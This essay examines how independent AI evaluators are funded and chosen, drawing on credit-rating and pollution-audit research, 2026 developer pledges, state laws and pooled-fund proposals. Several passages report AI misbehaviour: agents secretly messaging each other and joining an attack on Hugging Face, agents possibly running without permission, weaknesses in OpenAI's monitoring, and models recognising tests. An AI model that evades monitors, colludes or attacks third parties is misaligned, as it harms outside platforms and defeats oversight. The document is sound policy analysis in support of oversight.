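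Studies of other markets are also mixed. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012), in *Information effect of entry into credit ratings market*, found that when S&P entered the market for rating insurance companies, which another agency had long dominated, it applied stricter standards than the incumbent. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. Overall, competition among issuer-paid agencies sometimes lowers standards and can't be relied on to raise them.

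### Does it help if the user pays?

Having investors pay again may not solve the problem, even though they want accurate ratings. In *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou (2025) compare Egan-Jones, an American agency paid by investors, with other agencies and find that neither payment model gives consistently stricter or more accurate ratings. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than those of Egan-Jones, while Fitch's were less strict and no more accurate.

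Investors who pay for ratings have interests of their own. Insurers can hold less capital against highly rated bonds, so they are most attracted to bonds that have good ratings but pay high returns because the market thinks they are risky. Oxford Law Blogs' *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (2022) describes a study which found that Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, gave more favourable ratings to bonds with higher returns, particularly the kinds that insurers usually buy.

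Private ratings, which only the paying investor sees, show a similar pattern. After a proposal to change insurers' capital requirements, the life insurers it would hit hardest sharply increased their use of these ratings. Drexler and Polacek (2026), in *Market Knows Best*, estimate that the bonds were about three notches riskier than their ratings indicated. A substantial part of that extra risk was the difficulty of selling the bonds, so the ratings understated the risk of default by less than three notches.

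Users of AI evaluations can have mixed motives too. A business that has already built its products on a model might prefer a reassuring report to an accurate one.

### When more evaluators help and when they hurt

Investor-paid ratings can still be useful as a second opinion. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating* (Xia, 2014) found that S&P's ratings of a company became more responsive to the company's credit risk after Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, started covering it. The company hadn't hired Egan-Jones and couldn't dismiss it, so S&P had to expect Egan-Jones to expose its mistakes.

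This suggests that the effect of adding evaluators depends on who chooses among them. Each new evaluator gives the client another chance of a favourable result if the client chooses, but serves as a check on the others if somebody else assigns them.

The size of the difference is clear with the dangerous model from earlier examples, which succeeds at 25% of dangerous tasks and passes as safe if it scores below 20% on a 100-task test. Suppose three honest evaluators are available. All three may be skilled, or one may use prompts so clumsy that the model succeeds at only 15% of the tasks.

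| Arrangement | Chance of a pass if all three are skilled | Chance of a pass if one is clumsy |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider assigns one evaluator at random | 10% | 36% |
| The developer picks the likeliest to pass it | 10% | 89% |
| The developer hires all three and publishes any pass | 27% | 91% |
| An outsider assigns all three and follows the majority | 3% | 17% |

The evaluators are the same people doing the same work in every row. With one clumsy evaluator among them, the dangerous model passes about five times as often when the developer controls the choice and publication as it does under the majority rule. The majority rule also protects harmless models. One with a true rate of 15% would wrongly fail a single skilled evaluator's test about 11% of the time, but would fail at least two out of three only about 3% of the time. (All this assumes that the evaluators don't share a faulty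 grader or benchmark.)

Assigning an evaluator doesn't remove every pressure on it. If Becker and Milbourn are right, Moody's and S&P became more generous even though issuers couldn't avoid being rated by them, perhaps because issuers could still decide where to spend their fees. The Gujarat rules stopped factories from either choosing their auditors or rewarding them.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

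Gujarat had hundreds of factories and, in the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms. Under random assignment, an auditor who annoyed one factory was unlikely to be assigned to it again. But only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. With five developers and one random assignment a year, an evaluator would return to the same developer every five years on average, and might want a job or a research partnership with that developer in the meantime. The evaluator would therefore still have a reason to keep the developer's goodwill, even if the developer had no say in the assignment.

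Having few evaluators could be an advantage, because each would have more reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues make this point about concentrated audit markets, but add that American experience shows it isn't enough without supervision. They suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs. Longer assignments would suit AI evaluators, who can spend weeks adapting their software to a model, but would also give them more time to grow close to the developer.

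AI evaluation methods are also much less settled than pollution testing. The Gujarat engineers could check an auditor because both measured the same pollutants at the same outlet with the same equipment. When two AI evaluators disagree, one may have been careless or may have chosen a worse scaffold. A bonus for matching the second reading could backfire. If most evaluators used clumsy prompts, one that brought out more of a model's dangerous ability would look inaccurate and miss the bonus. Surprise visits would also work less well, because a model may recognise a test even when its developer doesn't know about it.

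An AI evaluator's reputation also rests on less evidence than a rating agency's. Rating agencies eventually learn which borrowers defaulted, although this can take ten years or more. If an AI evaluator calls a model safe and no disaster follows, the evaluator may have been right, or nobody may have tried to misuse the model before it was replaced.

Access may be the most serious difference. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory that didn't submit an audit, but about 30% of the factories in the experiment still submitted none in a given year, some because they had closed or weren't eligible. Moody's and S&P can rate an ordinary company without its cooperation by using its public accounts. They can't easily do this for complex products such as bundles of mortgages, where Becker and Milbourn note that issuers can avoid a rating by withholding information. Similarly, AI evaluators can test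 a released model without permission, but they need the developer's help to test it before release or without its safeguards. Even if a regulator assigned the evaluator at random and paid it generously, the developer could still decide how much it could test.

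## How third-party AI evaluators are funded and organised today

Developers still run most of the evaluations they cite when they release a model. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, traced every evaluation in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. Outside organisations ran the other 166 or so, about two per system card, and the same organisations appeared repeatedly in different developers' system cards.

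A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources provides most of the money for this outside work. The study found the funding significantly more concentrated than chance would produce, but this is a weak test because nobody awards grants at random. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that builds benchmarks and tracks AI progress, lists the donations of $70,000 or more it has received on its *Funders* page. Those with published amounts add up to about $50 million since 2022, and about 96% of that came from one foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names the same foundation among the main supporters of another safety research group.

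Like the makers of the heart drugs, a large funder can influence a field without asking anyone for a particular result. A foundation that worries about AI catastrophes will probably favour evaluators who look for them, and any resulting bias would be towards false alarms. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, pass on a related warning that evaluators and developers' staff share social circles and ideas about risk, and could become a "monoculture". Evaluators who think alike are more likely to make the same mistakes.

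Some evaluators also receive money from the developers whose models they help to test. The AI Safety Fund, for example, holds more than $10 million from leading developers and philanthropies. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists SecureBio, which tests developers' models for dangerous biological abilities.

The mapping study can only trace what evaluators and funders disclose. Counting evaluations also gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as a month of expert work. The balance between developers and outside evaluators also differs by subject. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 release reports from developers and found that they covered topics such as bias, privacy and environmental impact sparsely and often superficially, leaving much of that work to outsiders.

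### Donations, fees, taxes and investors

Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, says the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Fewer still test the most advanced models for severe risks. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* described a small number of specialised private evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, and a handful of government agencies.

METR relies on donations. In August 2026, it announced on its *Updates* page that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. CNBC (2026), in *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, compares this with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024 and reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. That is more than $1.4 million in new commitments per employee, so METR now seems shorter of skilled people and access to models than of money.

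METR lists The Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AI Security Institute among its donors, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones.

METR accepts large amounts of free use of AI companies' models. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) count an evaluator as controlling a philanthropic grant for as long as it runs, but as only partly controlling credits for free model use, because the company can withdraw them. In a disclosure quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR said that free access and work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies. It also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some of their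 staff, and that some people on the project the disclosure covered had close personal relationships with company employees.

According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive or work against their developers, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. It refuses any fee that depends on the result, takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and removes staff with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation.

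Charging for work made financial sense for Apollo Research. Its *18 Month Update* (2024) says that at the end of 2024 it was still looking for recurring seven-figure commitments from philanthropists, and that fundraising took up a lot of its leaders' time. A fee that covers the work also avoids the problem in Gujarat, where factories paid auditors too little to do the measurements, but a paying client can hire a different evaluator next time.

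In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and set up a separate team to sell safety products, starting with software that monitors AI agents. This also gives it a commercial interest in reporting that agents misbehave, since such reports help sell monitoring software.

Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. The British government gave the taskforce that became the institute an initial £100 million in 2023. Public funding means that neither body needs fees from developers, but it doesn't give them a right to test models. Founders Pledge (2026), a charity that advises donors, notes that testing by both bodies is voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 directs the US government to test leading models' hacking abilities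 before release, with up to 30 days of early access.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) gives an example of evaluators running short of time or access. The British institute tested GPT-5.5 before OpenAI released it but could not verify that the final version of the model's safeguards worked, so the public had only OpenAI's word that they did.

Government evaluators can also depend on one another. Adan and colleagues found that in three joint tests by the international network of government institutes, the institutes leading each test also ran the models. In the 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated material into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model. It is unclear from the published record whether Kenya's institute could have repeated the test on its own.

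Vals AI, a for-profit start-up that builds benchmarks for tasks in particular industries, raised $40 million in August 2026 and grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year, according to CNBC. Its investors will want a return, and the most likely buyers of its services may include the companies whose products it scores. Chatbot Arena already makes its money by selling services to companies whose models it scores.

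Accenture is the largest firm to enter the field. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that employees of Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would work inside Anthropic, testing its safeguards and whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic pays for the work directly. It said it does so because the work was urgent and independent evaluation had no settled source of funding, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. NPR notes that Accenture also has a separate arrangement with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, which the companies' press releases about the evaluation did not address. Accenture could therefore lose more than the evaluation fee if its findings were unwelcome.

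### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems, mostly written by professional mathematicians. OpenAI paid for its development, but Epoch AI did not say so publicly until December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems, far more than any earlier model. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI said OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, and that Epoch AI was keeping some problems back for independent checks.

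This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, but o3's score had been described in the preceding weeks as a result on an independent benchmark, so readers had no reason to ask what OpenAI had seen beforehand. A developer that knows the questions can tune its prompts and tools to them, even without training on the answers.

Epoch AI has since become much more open about its work for companies. It has committed to disclosing any industry sponsorship and any agreement that gives a company access to data. Other funders now support parts of FrontierMath. Coefficient Giving gave $70,000 for improvements in March 2025, and Schmidt Sciences funded a pilot for a new section of unsolved problems.

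OpenAI is still a client. Epoch AI's list for 2026 includes an audit of FrontierMath's data for OpenAI and a program that checks proposed solutions to the unsolved problems. Google DeepMind, another client, had its mathematics system evaluated on FrontierMath the same year. Epoch AI says it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do and puts any profit into its public research. Its page names its clients and gives amounts for most donations but not for company contracts, so readers can't tell how much Epoch AI depends on those clients.

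### What a small team can learn in a few days

Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions an independent evaluation needs. According to the standard, an evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for SecureBio to test OpenAI's Astra model before its release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit that schedule but got only four of the five days.

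In the earlier example of a dangerous model, suppose the evaluator can run five independent tasks per working day. In 20 days it completes 100 tasks, and the model has a 10% chance of wrongly passing as safe. If the evaluator has only four days, it completes 20 tasks and that chance rises to 23%. The real gap would be wider, because the evaluator has to adapt its software to the model before it can run any tasks, however little time it has.

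Other evaluators have told reporters about similar conditions. Palisade Research told NPR that testers often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that testers often share a single connection to the model with a usage cap, so they reach the cap before they finish testing. Good test questions are also expensive. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked for a harder hacking benchmark built on unpublished software flaws. Such flaws sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each, so even 20 tasks would cost $1 million to $2 million.

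Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that these problems arise because the testing is voluntary, so evaluators who want access have to stay on good terms with the companies. An investigation by METR last summer shows that refusing payment doesn't change that.

In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually open account of the terms. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free credits. The team spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and more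 than 70,000 messages and files. Each person would have had to read about 70 transcripts a day to finish them all, so the team handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable.

OpenAI also limited what METR could cover and publish. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the company's plans for preventing a repeat. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private version. In return, METR could describe these terms and say at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an explanation. METR reported that it had not.

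METR's team planned to visit OpenAI for about two days. After METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the team back twice and provided a much fuller set of transcripts on the second return visit. A short, fixed visit would have produced a weaker report. METR stands by its conclusions, but admits in a footnote that its worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some decisions about drafting and redactions. This is good evidence that an evaluator can feel pressure from a company that doesn't pay it.

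Broader access allows stronger conclusions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start running without permission on a small scale, but could not hide a large operation from an active investigation. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the breadth of access let METR put a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. In October 2026, METR also reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring from the inside and found new weaknesses, as METR had at Anthropic in March.

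### The pledges of September 2026

Until recently, developers promised very little outside testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI 25% on its commitments to have third parties replicate its evaluations, because OpenAI promised to work with outsiders only if it judged that a release needed deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible".

In September 2026, after a series of incidents like the one at Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company and give them access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same. On September 29, President Trump presented a one-page accord, signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA, in which the companies agreed to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The accord has no legal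 force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The companies had not yet decided who would pay the evaluators, how much they could see or whom they would report to.

The following month OpenAI dismissed three employees. A spokesperson said they had broken its policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was committed to embedding external assessors and was finalising contracts with them. The public statements don't settle which version is right. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, evaluators will learn less if employees become afraid to talk to them.

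In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research is to put six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on later models.
- Transluce, a nonprofit, has agreed to a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It also plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to decide on releases.
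- METR is to look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed, with freedom to choose what to investigate, and to check whether OpenAI's systems can recognise such behaviour.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is to examine training and report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

Under their own policies, Apollo would normally charge for such work and METR would not.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI gives it far less access than an employee has. Its team can see relevant code, training data and intermediate versions of models, but only for models, periods and questions that OpenAI has agreed to. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but not just because the information is unfavourable. Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised,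 although it may suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence that Apollo publishes. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain these limits publicly as essential to the deal.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners and the fact that it acted voluntarily, but argues that the agreements fall well short of what Altman promised in September. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord, which asked for less, and did not mention Altman's pledge. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's view that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that Apollo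 might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would catch them. If Apollo can't determine this, the honest result will be "not enough evidence", which careless readers could mistake for reassurance.

### What the law requires

Most current and proposed rules let the company being evaluated choose its evaluator. The table compares them. Where a rule doesn't specify who pays, whoever orders the evaluation presumably pays.

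| Rule | Status | Must developers get an outside evaluation? | Who chooses and pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Yes, yearly from 2028, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | The developer |
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | No | A company that wants one, from state-approved evaluators |
| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | No, but AI auditors must register by 2029 | Whoever hires the auditor |
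| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | No | A company that wants one, from up to five approved evaluators |
| EU Code of Practice | In use, voluntary to sign | Signatories must in certain cases | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill in Congress | Yes, every six months, for the very largest developers | Probably the developer, from licensed evaluators |

Illinois has gone furthest among the American states, with a law that requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit whether they comply with it, as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Developers must also publish a summary, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Kalkar and colleagues report that auditors must be competent and financially independent of the leading AI companies. Since the developer hires the auditor, this presumably rules out financial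 ties other than the audit fee. The audit covers only compliance, which is narrower than safety, so a developer could pass by following a weak safety plan.

California's two laws regulate evaluators and require nothing of developers. Under SB 813, an organisation can apply to a state agency to become an independent verification organisation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. Anthropic backed both bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day the governor signed them. Connecticut gives companies an incentive to take part by letting those that pass use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits.

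Developers of general-purpose AI models can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must ensure that qualified independent evaluators get adequate access, information and time. NPR notes that the Act itself doesn't require third-party evaluation, so this duty applies only to companies that chose to sign the Code. The European AI Office gained its powers to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models in August 2026.

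Licensing evaluators, as California does and Congress is considering, could help even if developers still choose among them. In the earlier example with three evaluators, the one the developer chose passed the dangerous model 89% of the time when one of the three used clumsy prompts, and 10% of the time when all three were skilled. A licensing body that kept out the clumsy evaluator would therefore remove most of the danger from evaluator shopping. But it would have to recognise bad methods, and Kalkar and colleagues, who themselves work for evaluation organisations, say the necessary standards don't yet exist. Fathom, which helped draft the FRONTIER Act, argues that without government oversight evaluators would depend on the big developers for revenue and start approving everything. Licensed evaluators would risk losing their licences if they did this, but their revenue would still come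 from the same few developers.

Two federal proposals combine licensing with regular evaluations. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have CAISI license evaluators to carry out audits twice a year. It would also protect evaluators from most lawsuits and override some state laws. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act followed in July and would have the Commerce Department issue licences. Both were still proposals in October 2026, when Kalkar and colleagues compared them.

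## Ways to fund and assign evaluators

Almost every law and pledge of 2026 lets developers choose their own evaluators. Developers can pay for outside evaluations under contract, or the money can come from donors, taxpayers, or a pooled fund. An administrator collects a pooled fund from several payers and spends it outside the tested companies' control. The source of the money affects who chooses the evaluator, how large a test can be, and whether anyone pays a second team to repeat it.

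| Design | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | What limits the scale | Who pays for replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with safeguards | The developer | The developer | What the developer wants to spend | The developer, when it sees a reason |
| Philanthropy | Foundations and other donors | Donors and evaluators, if the developer grants access | A few donors' priorities | Any donor who is interested |
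| Government team | Taxpayers | The government | Public budgets and salaries | The same government, or another one |
| Pooled fund | Developers, through fees | The fund's administrator | The level of the fees | A reserve inside the fund |

### Contracts with safeguards

A developer usually knows which of its own results look doubtful. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, outside assessors who repeat its members' tests sometimes rerun everything, but more often concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. This is a sensible use of money, since a score close to a threshold is the most likely to cross it when the test is repeated. Repeating a test can also expose a badly written grader or a result that depends on the exact wording of a prompt.

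But the developer decides which results count as surprising, and it may find bad results more surprising than good ones. Suppose it orders a repeat only when its model fails a 100-task safety test, and then relies on the second score. The dangerous model from the earlier examples would then pass 19% of the time instead of 10%, even if both evaluators were honest.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes safeguards for this kind of contract. Lead auditors would own no shares in the company they audit, and people moving between auditors and developers, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Standard contract terms would make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. Audit firms would also keep auditing apart from consulting. (Arthur Andersen was earning millions in consulting fees from Enron when it overlooked signs of fraud in the company's accounts.)

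Another safeguard limits how much an auditor earns from any one client. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but the paper says AI auditors probably could not meet it. An evaluator paid equally by five developers, with no other clients, would get 20% of its income from each. It would need more than a quarter of its income from other work to stay under 15%, and more than half to stay under 10%.

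*Frontier AI Auditing* considers these safeguards insufficient. It defines four levels of assurance, from a few weeks of testing that relies heavily on what the company says to continuous checks that would catch deliberate deception. From the third level up, it calls for funding from someone other than the audited company. It also calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, but doesn't recommend one because there is so little evidence about how they perform.

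### What the independence standard leaves out

The most developed independence standard for AI evaluators is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. The forum is a network of evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs. Under AEF-1, the developer must not control the evaluator, payment must not depend on the findings, and evaluators must disclose possible conflicts of interest.

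In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard has large gaps. Its checklist covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors", so it misses people who left last month or hope to start next month. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about the previous 48 months. One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR assessed the company in November 2026, and the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No". Bak-Coleman links to the disclosures in METR's own report, so METR doesn't seem to have hidden the job discussion, but the standard gave it no reason to act on it.

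AEF-1 bars control by the developer under test but doesn't expressly bar control by a rival. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of the organisations assessing OpenAI from the inside. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would let Goodfire continue the assessment. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic has any say in Goodfire's work, but a rival benefits when an evaluator wrongly reports a problem. Under a stricter rule used by American heart specialists, an expert with ties to a competing manufacturer can discuss a guideline but can't vote on the recommendations affected.

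These examples show gaps in the rules, but they don't show that anyone's findings were biased. Closing every gap would exclude many of the people who know how to do the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a reasonable compromise, in which recent employees of a developer do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor who has no such ties.

Even with disclosure rules, a developer can still retaliate against an evaluator by refusing access next time. In September 2026, more than 100 signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, asked for protection against this kind of retaliation. They also asked each developer to admit several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements. The signatories want evaluators to be confident of their funding even after unflattering findings, but they don't say who should provide it.

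### Donors

Donor funding is one option. A foundation can keep paying an evaluator that a developer has come to dislike, and it can pay for work that no client would order, such as repeating someone else's evaluation. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht credits safety-minded donors with sustaining evaluators in the field's early years and letting them study future dangers that commercial customers had no reason to pay for.

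Leicht objects on political grounds that many of the same donors also fund policy groups that campaign for compulsory evaluations, so those groups are in effect lobbying for the evaluators' income. He also thinks alarming results bring evaluators attention, and that a headline about a model that misbehaves in 1% of tests draws almost as much of it as one about 50%. Both incentives push evaluators towards false alarms.

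Other donors may gain from false reassurance. The first part of Bak-Coleman's critique, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), describes how the forum's members depend on billionaires and foundations with ties to the AI industry. It points out that AEF-1 doesn't require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies. A donor with a large holding in one developer has an interest in how that developer's evaluations turn out, even if the evaluator takes no money from the developer. Evaluators could publish their donors' holdings at very little cost.

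Donations don't buy access, however, and METR still had to investigate OpenAI on OpenAI's terms.

Leicht proposes separating the people who order evaluations from those who carry them out. Evaluators would become ordinary businesses with no political mission, and government institutes or civil society groups would hire them.

### Government teams

A government can legally require developers to give its evaluators access, although Britain and the United States have so far relied mostly on voluntary agreements. It can also share weapons secrets with its own staff and pay for a larger team than all but a few donors would support. *Frontier AI Auditing* put the UK's AI Security Institute at more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, when METR had at most 50 employees and Apollo Research about 20.

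The main objection is that a government team depends on whichever government is in power. Kalkar and colleagues mention political shifts, funding restrictions and salary caps as reasons to keep even the body that supervises evaluators at some distance from the state. Governments can also have a stake in the results. A minister who wants a national company to win the AI race, or whose department has bought its model, may prefer reassuring ones.

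Governments can also hire contractors. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that in February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI, authorised Scale AI to test models on its behalf. This opened testing to smaller developers and meant the government didn't have to build everything itself. But each developer could decide whether to share its results with the institute, which makes selective disclosure easy. Scale AI also had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with developers, because its main business is supplying training data for AI.

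In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) consider governments, governments with contractors, third parties on grants, and developers as possible designers of evaluations. They use nine criteria to match each evaluation to a body that is capable of designing it and suitable for the job. For example, a government seems a natural choice to design a test that needs classified knowledge of weapons, but not a test of office work.

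### A fund that companies pay into but don't run

In a pooled fund, developers pay for evaluations but do not choose who does them. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, proposed a voluntary version. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which Koivula and Tlaie put at roughly $10–50 million. An independent non-profit would administer the fund, which would select and pay the assessors and rotate them after a set period. The Frontier Model Forum would provide the initial funding.

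Their model is TÜV, the German inspection service. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The comparison is imperfect because AI companies have less reason to pay for strict inspections voluntarily. A brewer whose boiler exploded lost his own brewery, while much of the damage from a dangerous AI model could fall on people who have nothing to do with its developer.

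Experience with voluntary pooling has not been very encouraging. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund started in October 2023 with a little over $10 million, according to Gizmodo's *Google, Microsoft Offer Measly $10 Million to Protect the World from AI* (2023). Amazon had just put $4 billion into Anthropic. *Frontier AI Auditing* very roughly estimates that an audit at its second level of assurance, which lasts several months, would cost $1 million or more, so the fund could have paid for about ten such audits.

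Kalkar and colleagues published a compulsory version in November 2026. It would work like this:

1. A law makes developers pay fees in advance, on a sliding scale that reflects how many models they have and how hard those models are to assess.
2. An oversight body decides which evaluators are qualified. A separately governed administrator collects the fees and hires the evaluators. Neither the developers nor the evaluators help to govern it.
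3. Qualified evaluators bid for each job by submitting a plan that states the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence they need. The administrator first rejects inadequate plans and only then compares prices. If several evaluators qualify, it rotates the work or holds a competition.
4. The developer can object that an evaluator has a conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it can't pick a replacement.
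5. The administrator pays when the evaluator reaches agreed milestones, such as finishing data collection, handing over evidence that others can inspect, and submitting the final assessment. A favourable result earns nothing extra, and neither does finding more failures.
6. A protected reserve pays for replication, retesting and work after incidents. Written rules say when the administrator must release the money, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator can veto it.

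The administrator can pay evaluators without seeing their findings, which makes it harder to reward a welcome result, even by accident. The bidding plan is also a form of preregistration, because evaluators must record and justify any later change.

Milestone payments also have a drawback, because an evaluator on a fixed payment keeps more of it by doing less work, as some of Gujarat's auditors did. Kalkar and colleagues rely on inspection to prevent this. The oversight body would review the most important evaluations, any that attract credible complaints, and some chosen at random. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to do more testing at its own expense, and after repeated failures it would get no new work.

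The strongest objection is that almost none of this exists. Legislators would have to create the administrator and the oversight body, and somebody would have to write standards for judging evaluators. A central administrator would also be an obvious target for capture. Developers shut out of its governance could still lobby the politicians who set its fees, and an administrator with a favourite method could impose it on the whole field. The proposal includes fixed terms for the committee that assigns work, outside approval of the budget and a yearly audit of the accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that the body supervising auditors should have many board members from outside both AI and auditing, and that several governments should appoint them.

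Insurers could also pay for evaluations. They lose money if they underestimate a risk, so *Frontier AI Auditing* describes them as natural customers for accurate audits. This incentive is strongest for ordinary losses that insurers expect to cover. They have much less reason to pay for research into a catastrophe that their policies exclude or that would bankrupt them anyway.

### What the precedents show

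Kalkar and colleagues draw on several existing institutions, each of which supports only part of their design.

The closest parallel to compulsory fees is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created after Enron's collapse and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. Public companies and broker-dealers must pay it a fee or face legal action. But the fee funds the supervision of audit firms, and each company still hires and pays its own auditor. The PCAOB is a good precedent for the oversight body, but it offers little evidence about taking away the client's choice of auditor.

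Drug companies have paid fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992. The agency decides whether a drug is safe enough to sell, but it relies mostly on trials that the company designed and ran.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an independent review of a financial firm at the firm's expense, and can either appoint the reviewer itself or let the firm appoint one. This power is the nearest precedent for ordering a second AI evaluation when the first looks doubtful.

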